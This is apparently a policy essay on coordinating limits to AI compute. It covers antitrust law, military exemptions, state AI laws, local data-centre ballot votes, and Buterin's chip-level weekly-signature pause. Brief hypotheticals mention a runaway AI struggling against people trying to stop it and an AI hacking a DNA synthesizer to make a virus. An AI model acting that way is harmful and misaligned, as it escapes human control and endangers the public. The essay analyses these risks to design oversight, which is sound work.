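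American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared compute limit might get the second, more lenient treatment, but safety is a weaker defence than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court said Congress had chosen competition, and a private group couldn't override that choice on the grounds that competition itself was harmful. An AI company that defended a shared limit by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

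Governments have also taken legal action against competitors for jointly slowing down a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public, whereas pollution controls protect it. That difference should matter to a court weighing benefits, but it is uncertain how much.

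| What the developers do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| One pauses on its own | Lawful |
| Several pause after separate decisions | Usually lawful, but messages between them could suggest an agreement |
| They share safety findings | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
| They adopt a common safety test | Often defensible, if it isn't a way to shut out rivals |
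| They agree to cap training or delay releases | Risky |
| They jointly ask the government for a limit | Protected, even if it would help them commercially |
| They follow a limit that the government imposes | Lawful |

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer pause when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work, and all would resume once adequate safeguards exist. The paper describes four ways to run the scheme, which are public pressure, an agreement, a shared auditor and a legal duty, and warns that it must not break competition law. A legal duty is the safest of the four, but it requires the state.

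Antitrust law allows a middle way that resembles the arrangement in Raymond Basin. In 1943 the US Supreme Court allowed California's raisin growers to restrict sales under a plan that they had requested and a state commission had approved. Later cases require the state to have a clear policy and actively supervise the plan. In 2015 the court refused this protection from antitrust law to a North Carolina board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had driven non-dentists out of teeth whitening without active state supervision. Developers could therefore write much of their own compute limit if a public body reviewed it and could reject it. At the federal level, the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

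Recent decisions have mostly made cooperation less certain. The two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among rivals in December 2024. A law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November.

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Each company could promise evaluators separately, but coordination requires the companies to agree on a restraint on them all, which competition law makes harder. The companies also disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed. ETV Bharat's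 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The voluntary White House accord at the end of that month couldn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. The president could sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, but he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called for such rules on 9 September. Asking for a law is the legally safe way for rivals to seek a common limit, but it also leaves the most to one government.

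Competition law is inconvenient here, but it is also useful. An agreement among the leading developers to cap training could protect the public, or it could protect those developers from newcomers and let them charge more. They would find it harder to abuse a limit they had to defend in public before a sceptical supervisor than one they settled in private. Decentralists want this kind of check.

### Armies outside the limit

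A state that enforces a compute limit on everyone else will be tempted to exempt its own armed forces, as Buterin complained. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves out national defence. Governments understandably want these exemptions because they can't see what rival armies are doing and don't want rivals to see what theirs are doing. But if every government does this, the limit will cover only the projects that worry other governments least.

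The exemption would also weaken the layers below, because armies use the companies that those layers govern. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If military work were exempt, a developer that wanted to exceed the limit could seek a military sponsor for the run, then use what it learned in its commercial models. In the earlier example with invented risks, one developer still left a 10 percent chance of catastrophe after the other 19 had shut down completely, and an exempt military project could be that remaining developer.

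Military customers can also press a company to drop limits it has set for itself. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Punishing a company for keeping its own rules directly conflicts with Ostrom's seventh principle, which holds that governments should not challenge the right of resource users to make such rules.

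States sometimes bind their armies through arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military stockpiles and lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme for years after signing it. Inspection is harder for compute than for nerve gas because a data centre has many legitimate uses and its contents are secret.

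A limit on the number of chips would avoid some of this difficulty. Rival governments could count the chips each army received from the factories without learning what the army computed on them. The count would have to include military orders from the start, because the Defense Production Act also lets the US government put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

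## Restraint by many governments: climate, state AI laws and data-centre votes

Rival governments may take years to agree to count one another's AI chips, if they ever do. Climate negotiators have had similar trouble agreeing on carbon dioxide. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom (2009) argued that others should start cutting emissions without waiting for a global agreement.

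### Acting before there is a treaty

Ostrom objected to relying on a single global policy because citizens and firms were unlikely to trust it enough to act on it, and because each country could benefit from other countries' emissions cuts while making none itself. She wanted households, cities, regions and nations to cut emissions at their own level, share information and monitor one another. She thought the main advantage was that people could try many methods and compare the results.

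A city has little reason to spend money on slowing climate change, because nearly all of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. But many measures that reduce emissions also have local benefits. Suppose a new bus line costs $10 million and gives residents $12 million worth of cleaner air and shorter journeys. The city will build it for those benefits alone, and the rest of the world will benefit from the lower emissions. If the local benefits were worth only $3 million, the city would probably not build the line, however much it helped the climate.

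Ostrom did not oppose a treaty. She acknowledged that when governments act separately, some will do nothing, some will adopt rules that conflict with their neighbours', and some restricted activity will move to places without the restriction, which economists call leakage.

Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, notes that other scholars had begun looking for workable policies below the global level because global negotiations were slow. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a later defence of Ostrom's argument, claims at least six advantages for polycentric systems, including competition and cooperation among decision makers. Studies of what separate governments and companies achieved are less encouraging.

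In 2020 Angel Hsu and colleagues found that about 60 percent of more than 1,000 European cities in the Covenant of Mayors, a voluntary climate pledge, were on track to meet their targets for that year. The Brookings Institution studied the 100 largest American cities the same year and found that only 45 had both a target and a baseline to measure it against. Roughly two thirds of the cities it could assess were behind on their targets. Some of the reported progress may not be real. Kevin Gurney and colleagues (2021) compared 48 American cities' own emission figures with independent estimates and found that the cities under-reported their emissions by 18 percent on average.

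Companies faced few consequences for missing their emission targets. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets for 2020. About 9 percent missed their targets and another 31 percent stopped mentioning them, and the press reported little of this.

Binding rules did better, at least in the American north-east, where a group of states has capped power-plant emissions since 2009. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff (2015) estimated that the region's emissions would have been 24 percent higher without the programme. Power companies offset some of the cut by burning more gas in neighbouring states as they burned less coal inside the region. But gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same electricity, so total emissions still fell.

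Global emissions from fossil fuels have kept rising since 2009 despite these efforts. They might have risen faster without the cities and states, but there is no way to test this. Voluntary targets often failed or disappeared even though many of the measures behind them paid for themselves, which is more worrying for a limit on dangerous AI.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has been very successful even though it is a single global policy of the kind Ostrom thought inadequate by itself. Every country has joined, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals on the treaty's original lists.

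Scott Barrett, whose experiments on catastrophe thresholds were described earlier, attributes much of this to the treaty's trade restrictions. Members could not buy the restricted chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them. Suppose trade in the affected goods is worth 25 to a country, and joining costs it 10 because substitutes are more expensive. The country loses its trade with members if it stays out, and it pays the 10 and loses its trade with outsiders if it joins.

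| Members' share of the country's trade | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 15 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Stay out |
| 70 percent | 17.5 | 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 | Either |
| 80 percent | 20 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Join |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefit of the ozone layer itself. In this example, once members account for more than 70 percent of the trade, every remaining country has a selfish reason to join. The real treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so countries that joined later faced a large bloc from the start.

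The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and the American government calculated that the cuts were worth making even if nobody else made them. Measurements of the air could also reveal cheating, which they can't do for a forbidden training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and a study the next year traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

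The countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines could use trade in the same way, by selling only to countries that accept a compute limit. This would work well against a country that has to import its chips. It would work badly against a rival that is learning to make its own, which is the kind of country members are more likely to worry about.

### What the state AI laws require

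Two American states have written similar laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | Much the same, plus registration with a new state office |
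| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's penalties are graduated in Ostrom's sense, though $3 million is trivial for a company of this size. More importantly, neither law limits compute, so a developer can train a model of any size as long as it publishes its plan, follows it and reports what goes wrong. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

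Other states have regulated different things. Illinois has restricted AI in hiring and psychotherapy. Texas bans developing AI that encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The White House and the industry call the result a patchwork that will hurt growth. Ostrom valued such variety, but it is costly for a small company that sells in 50 states. Cost is a weaker objection to the California and New York laws, whose main duties cover only a handful of very large developers.

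### Federal attempts to override them

President Trump has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. That year the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad federal ban on such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the proposed policy is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's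 law.

Opponents of a state law can press the state to weaken it even if they have no authority to cancel it. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the original, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

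Congress could override the states far more securely. A draft bill by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, but let them regulate its use. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes this June 2026 version.

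The terms changed after Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

A freeze turns the federal rule into a ceiling, so if Congress makes the rule too weak, no state can strengthen it. A floor lets states add to the rule but not weaken it, which suits a risk where the least careful developer may cause most of the danger. But someone has to decide whether a state's law is stricter than the federal one, which is hard if the state requires faster incident reports, say within 24 hours, but imposes smaller fines.

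### Forty-one local votes

The limits with the most popular support came from towns rather than states or Congress. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 40 results that favoured limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large projects.

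Some reports overstated the results. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Bonatesta's breakdown, grouped a little differently here, shows less drastic results.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, often only on large sites | 12 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
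| Approved zoning rules, financial guarantees or a right to vote on projects | 5 |
| Refused land or an agreement that a project needed | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in an advisory vote | 9 |
| Rejected an extra review of projects | 1 |

Twenty of the 41 therefore ban or pause construction, and nine have no legal force. All the measures in Illinois were advisory.

Ohio had more data-centre ballot measures than any other state. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) gives the unofficial results, published a week after the election. County boards had until 24 November to certify them, but the margins were large enough that late ballots were unlikely to change many outcomes.

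| Place in Ohio | Measure | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | Developers must back promises about jobs and taxes with a bond to get tax breaks, and limit noise | 87 percent |
| Trenton | Ban above 25 megawatts | 80 percent |
| Urbana | Ban above 7.5 megawatts | 77 percent |
| Hubbard | Ban on all data centres | 76 percent |
| Oregon | Ban above 25 megawatts | 61 percent |
| Grove City | Public vote on any project above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day | 54.6 percent |

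The process had much in common with the communities Ostrom admired. Residents wrote many of the rules. Citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures scheduled by September, according to Byrne's *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (2026). Towns also copied from one another, and nine Ohio communities used text modelled on a proposed statewide amendment, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Voters also punished officials, removing three commissioners in Piqua, after the city approved a Meta data centre, and the mayor of Urbana.

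Money seems to have mattered less than it does in blockchain voting, where people can buy votes directly. Companies and their allies lost nearly everywhere despite spending more. A campaign group quoted by Capital B says they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, though the group has an interest in the figure and the true ratio could be far lower.

State authorities have been slower to act. Maine's legislature passed a bill in April to pause permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reports that at least 21 of the state's municipalities had already adopted similar restrictions. This is an advantage of having many centres of decision, since the governor's veto did not stop the municipalities.

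### What the voters wanted to limit

Most of the reasons voters gave concerned the data centres themselves. WVXU's reporter, Isabel Nissley, heard most about electricity bills, followed by noise, pollution, water and secrecy. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, told WOWO that she does not oppose AI in general but thinks the industry has ignored local interests.

Some people may also have been voting against AI itself. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it cannot separate fear of dangerous AI from annoyance about power bills.

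The measures limited things that neighbours notice. The most common approach was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes this as roughly the line between what people think of as a normal data centre and the giant ones. One measure in Kansas put a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

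A 25-megawatt cap still allows a great deal of AI training. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 of them. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they perform

18,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

They would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 16 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in a little over five months. Under Urbana's much lower cap, a data centre could still pass the EU threshold in less than eight weeks. In Trenton, a 30-megawatt site would be illegal even if it only streamed films.

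The two kinds of limit also differ in what would satisfy their supporters. Many neighbours will have less to object to if a company builds its own power plant, recycles its water and puts up a wall against the noise. National Law Review gives developers similar advice. But these changes don't make the computing any safer. Ostrom's bus line has the same weakness, because local benefits motivate only as much restraint as local people want.

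### Leakage and where refused projects went

A town that refuses a data centre reduces the world's computing only if the company does not build the same capacity elsewhere. The leakage rate is

leakage = extra capacity built elsewhere ÷ capacity refused

Suppose a town refuses a 100-megawatt data centre and the company therefore builds an extra 70 megawatts in another county. Leakage is 70 percent, and the net cut is 30 megawatts.

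Leakage depends on how many other places are willing to host a data centre. If ten towns are suitable and six companies each want one site, a company that is refused by one town can go to one of the four spare towns. The first four refusals therefore have 100 percent leakage, but each later refusal removes one data centre. In a country the size of the United States, forty scattered votes may be more like the first four refusals than the fifth.

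Two cases show how refused projects can move. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre that wanted the city's recycled water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and redesigned the cooling to use very little water. State regulators approved the project's power contract that December. The city's refusal had limited the project's water use but not its computing. In October 2025 Microsoft withdrew a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Three months later neighbouring Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centres, though the company may have intended to build them anyway.

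National figures cover refusals much better than relocations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter of 2026. That total could include projects that moved to a neighbouring county as well as those that were abandoned. Some analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect projects to shift to other states. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) suggests that they go wherever people have no chance to refuse. This is plausible, but it comes from a blog essay rather than a count. There seems to be no published estimate of the overall leakage rate.

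Refusals can still slow AI down, because a company that has to start again at a new site may lose a year or more. They also help companies that have already built data centres. WVXU expects Ohio projects that have permits to go ahead largely as planned, and National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will face less competition and may charge higher rents. A developer with plenty of its own capacity could gain an advantage over its rivals.

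Leakage hardly matters to residents who are worried about noise, because the noise moves with the data centre. A town can protect itself from a data centre by passing it on to someone else, which is the kind of behaviour Stern warned about when local bodies push burdens onto outsiders. This does not protect the town from dangerous AI, because a model trained 500 miles away endangers its residents as much as one trained next door.

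### Lax rules, strict rules and large markets

Governments that compete for data centres have a reason to weaken their rules. According to CBPP, a Washington research group that studies public budgets, 40 states subsidize data centres, and Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year in revenue. Poorer towns can have a lot to gain from data centres. Ted Neitzke, mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, worries about what will happen to his city's schools and roads without development, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026).

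At the moment, though, some of the competition is towards restriction. States began trimming their subsidies in 2026, and Virginia's senate proposed ending a sales-tax exemption worth about $1.9 billion. Democrats who had campaigned partly for a pause on new data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Texas alone accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030, so a pause there would close off far more alternative sites than pauses in any number of small towns. McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the day after the election, the town of Hollis, Maine, lowered the size threshold for its planned pause from 25,000 square feet to 2,500.

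Large markets can also make rules stricter elsewhere. Political scientists call this the California effect, because carmakers met California's pollution standards to sell there and other states then adopted them. The effect depends on the market being too valuable to abandon and on one version of the product being cheaper to make than several. AI safety reporting fits well because a developer can write one plan and publish it everywhere. New York took much of its final text from California, and the federal draft of June 2026 used California's $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

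Costly rules are less likely to spread. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, 12 percent of it in one state, so leaving that state would cost it $2.4 billion. It would spend $50 million on safety reports to stay, but it would leave rather than accept a compute limit that cost it $5 billion. If three states of that size adopted the same limit together, leaving would cost $7.2 billion, and the developer would do better to comply. Companies sometimes give up at least part of a market. In 2024 Meta kept some of its Llama models out of the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation.

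This suggests that a few governments could reduce leakage without a treaty by regulating the sale of models. A sales rule can cover a model wherever the developer trained it, while a rule about data centres covers only those in the government's own territory. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions similarly affected countries outside the treaty. American law may allow a state to do this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state could similarly ban the sale of any model whose developer had broken a compute limit. The developer would have to prove that it had complied, for instance with the signed records described earlier. But a sales rule would not restrict an army, or a company that kept its most dangerous model for its own use.

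## A pause that no single authority controls

Vitalik Buterin has sketched a limit built into industrial AI chips, which would apply to both armies and companies. The chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed permission for them to run every week. He presents this as a fallback in case milder measures are too weak.

### Defence and liability first

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted markets to drive technology forward. Buterin shares the enthusiasm but doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead to the right technologies. He wants to speed up the ones that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as air filters against infection, open-source vaccines and secure software. He calls this programme d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Where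 attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power and keeps it.

In *d/acc*, his January 2025 follow-up, he addressed the objection he found most compelling, that good defences might take decades. Some AI safety researchers expected AI to match people within three years and far surpass them within another three. If they were right, someone would also have to slow the dangerous technology.

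His first answer was legal liability, which doesn't need a cost threshold that new methods could make obsolete. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI does, and then the companies that build models or offer them as a service, because many users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's DNA synthesizer and used it to make a virus, the laboratory would owe damages, which would give every laboratory a reason to secure its machines.

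Liability appeals to decentralists because many courts apply it and injured people start the cases, much as Pasadena started the one over Raymond Basin. But courts award damages only after the harm, and liability doesn't cover armies. If he were convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would turn to limits on the chips.

### How the weekly permission would work

The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Buterin gives only an outline of the mechanism, but a working version might look like this:

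1. The factory builds a trusted component into every industrial AI chip. The component stores a public key for each of three international bodies, which lets it check their signatures but not forge them.
2. Each week, every body signs a short message containing only the number of the week.
3. The bodies publish their signatures, and owners copy them to their chips.
4. The component checks all three signatures and lets the chip run for another week.
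5. If a signature is missing, the chip stops at the end of the week and stays off until the bodies have all signed.

At least one of the bodies would have no ties to any military. Laptops and other consumer hardware would need no signatures.

The message contains no serial number, so the same signatures keep every chip running. Once they are public, nobody can withhold them from a particular company or country. The three bodies could still collude by announcing a pause and secretly giving their signatures to a favoured army. Buterin's optional safeguard is for the component to require proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, where everyone else could copy them.

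He argues, figuratively, that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. He also thinks ten or a hundred times less compute could decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast struggle against the people trying to stop it.

How long a cut remains effective depends on how quickly training methods improve. At the slow end of the range given earlier, where the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, better methods would offset a tenfold cut after about two years. At the fast end, they would offset it in less than seven months, and a hundredfold cut in a little over a year. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need compute to test them. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

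### What three signatures do

All three bodies must agree to keep the chips running, so a veto by any one of them would stop most of the world's AI, whereas a veto in the UN Security Council usually keeps things as they are.

That makes accidents a serious problem. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 0.1 percent of weeks, or about once in 19 years. There are 156 signatures in a year, so the chance that at least one is missing is

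1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percent. If two signatures out of three were enough, a false stop would require two failures in the same week. There are three possible pairs, so the yearly chance is roughly

52 × 3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00016

or about 0.02 percent. But a single body could then no longer halt anything.

| Signatures required | Bodies needed to stop the chips | Chance of a false stop in a year |
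|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.02 percent |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.0002 percent |

If 10 million chips rent for $2 an hour each, a false stop would cost $480 million a day, not counting the harm to hospitals and businesses that depend on the chips.

With a one-week grace period, the chips would stop only after a body had missed two weeks in a row. That would bring the yearly chance of a false stop under three of three down to about 0.02 percent too, and one body could still impose a pause, though a week later. This assumes that missing one week doesn't make missing the next more likely, which is true when someone forgets an appointment but not when the cause is a war or a lawsuit.

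The internet already has a similar arrangement. ICANN, which coordinates web addresses, holds a ceremony about four times a year to sign the keys that protect the address system, and at least three of seven volunteers must be present. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed the ceremony by a few days, but nothing broke because each ceremony covers several months.

International bodies can also fail for political reasons. The World Trade Organization's appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Under a three-of-three rule, a government that could paralyse one keyholder in this way could switch off the world's industrial AI without using a key itself.

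### Capture, collusion and lost keys

The comparison between the two rules changes if someone deliberately takes control of a body. Suppose each body has an independent 5 percent chance of capture over ten years.

| What the captor wants | Chance of success under 3 of 3 | Chance of success under 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the chips, perhaps for blackmail | 14 percent | 0.7 percent |
| To keep them running through an emergency | 0.01 percent | 0.7 percent |

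A three-of-three rule therefore protects much better than two of three against a captor who wants to prevent a pause, but much worse against one who wants to force a pause. People should prefer it if they think uncontrolled AI is the greater danger, and two of three if they worry more about blackmail.

Both rules lose much of their value if the bodies aren't independent. Suppose there are signs of danger, and each body has a 50 percent chance of refusing to sign. If they decide separately, the chance that the chips stop is 87.5 percent when all three must sign and 50 percent when only two must. If all three follow the same government, the chance is 50 percent under either rule. Bodies with different funders, host countries and members would be harder for a single actor to control.

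A pause also has to last. Suppose all three bodies begin one, and each week after that, every body still refusing has a 2 percent chance of giving in for good. Each body then has about a 35 percent chance of holding out for a year. The pause has a 73 percent chance of lasting the year under three of three, where one body's refusal is enough to maintain it, but only a 28 percent chance under two of three, where two must keep refusing.

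Losing a key would disrupt the chips more than having one stolen. A thief with one key can sign in place of its owner, which takes away that body's power to call a pause, but can't stop the chips while the owner keeps signing. If a body loses its only copy of a key, every chip stops permanently, so the component would need a way to accept a replacement. Whoever could approve the replacement would hold much of the power that the three signatures were meant to divide.

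Requiring approval from all three bodies does not fully pass the "no single gatekeeper" test, because any one body can deny compute to everyone. But that body can't deny compute only to its enemies, which is the abuse decentralists fear most. Requiring approval from two of the three passes the test more easily, provided no two bodies answer to the same government.

### Compared with a village commons

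The soft pause divides power, as Ostrom's commons did, but in most other ways it is nearly their opposite.

A chip either runs or doesn't, so the keyholders have no small penalty for a first offence. They can't punish one reckless developer without stopping everybody, much like players in game theory models who give up on cooperation after a single breach. A somewhat softer design could run chips at full speed with three signatures and half speed with two, so that one missing signature would slow everybody down instead of stopping them.

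The rule is also the same everywhere, so a hospital in Nairobi and a frontier laboratory in California would lose their chips in the same week. The farmers of Valencia, by contrast, set their own order for taking water in a drought. Under the pause, users don't make the rule, since neither developers nor data-centre owners hold a key. There is a case for excluding developers, who gain from taking risks with other people's lives, but excluding the public is harder to justify. A citizen panel could hold one of the keys, although its randomly chosen members would need help to keep it safe.

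The scheme has an advantage over the village when the first breach could be catastrophic, because the chips stop unless three bodies decide they should continue, whereas a water guard has to catch a thief. The shared penalty would also give every developer a strong reason to watch the others, since all of them could lose a year of business through one company's recklessness.

### Getting the component into the chips

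Chip makers are unlikely to install such a component voluntarily. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that putting kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but the danger is real, because a flaw in a component shared by every chip could expose them all at once.

Governments would therefore have to require it, and because the supply chain is concentrated, a few of them could do so. Taiwan could make it a condition of manufacturing advanced chips, and the United States could make it a condition of selling them. The scheme would depend on states mainly at the start. After that, the three bodies would decide each week whether the chips ran, much as the pumpers of Raymond Basin seldom needed the court once it had issued a judgment.

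The manufacturer would still need oversight. If it could update the component's software on its own, it could remove the limit or add a hidden one, which would give it more power than any keyholder. A credible design would have to let rival governments inspect the plans and open randomly chosen chips. Buterin also relies on random inspection. As with samples of a training run, checking a few dozen chips would probably expose widespread cheating. But inspectors would need access to the site, which might be a military one.

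Chips already sold would not have the component. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled every year and all new chips carried it, the uncovered share of compute would fall to a third after one year, a tenth after a little over two, and a hundredth after a little over four. If the stock only doubled each year, reaching a tenth would take more than three years. Governments could speed this up by buying back old chips or by requiring owners to register them and prove where the chips are. Announcing the rule early would slow it down, since anyone who disliked the rule would stock up on unrestricted chips first.

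States could refuse by keeping their old chips, removing the component, or making chips without it. China, which is building its own chip industry, has little reason to accept a switch that it suspects Washington could control. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, but Nvidia denied installing any.

Coinlive reports an exchange between Buterin and a critic who thought it naive to expect a pause of this size without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but thought it would be easier than other kinds of pause. He argued that the important decisions would come before the dangerous period, and that a government that wanted to defect would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, rather than secretly flip a few switches.

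This reply works well for governments that join and later change their minds, but it is much weaker for a government that never joins, because that government can spend years preparing. Buterin's political answer is to apply limits to everyone equally. He rejects a plan by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a limit. A rival is more likely to accept a switch that would also stop American chips, though no one knows whether China would.

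### Other pauses built into hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which combines limits inside chips with tracking of chips and control of their production and sale. The paper compares these three parts to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. By that standard, Buterin's component is only one of the three parts needed. To explain why prevention matters, the paper compares it to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers can spend the money, whereas an audit finds unpaid tax afterwards.

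One hardware mechanism for a pause is offline licensing. In a typical version, each licence lets one chip do a certain amount of computing, after which the owner needs a new licence. Withholding the new licence could stop a single offender while everyone else carried on, which makes graduated penalties possible. But whoever issues the licences could also refuse one to a critic or a competitor.

James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a more flexible design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor beside the AI chip monitors its work and enforces rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run. Countries could agree that changing a rule requires signatures from several of them. Without those signatures, the current rules would stay in force, whereas chips under Buterin's scheme stop when signatures are missing. That is safer for hospitals but slower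 in an emergency, because the signatories would have to agree to tighten the rules.

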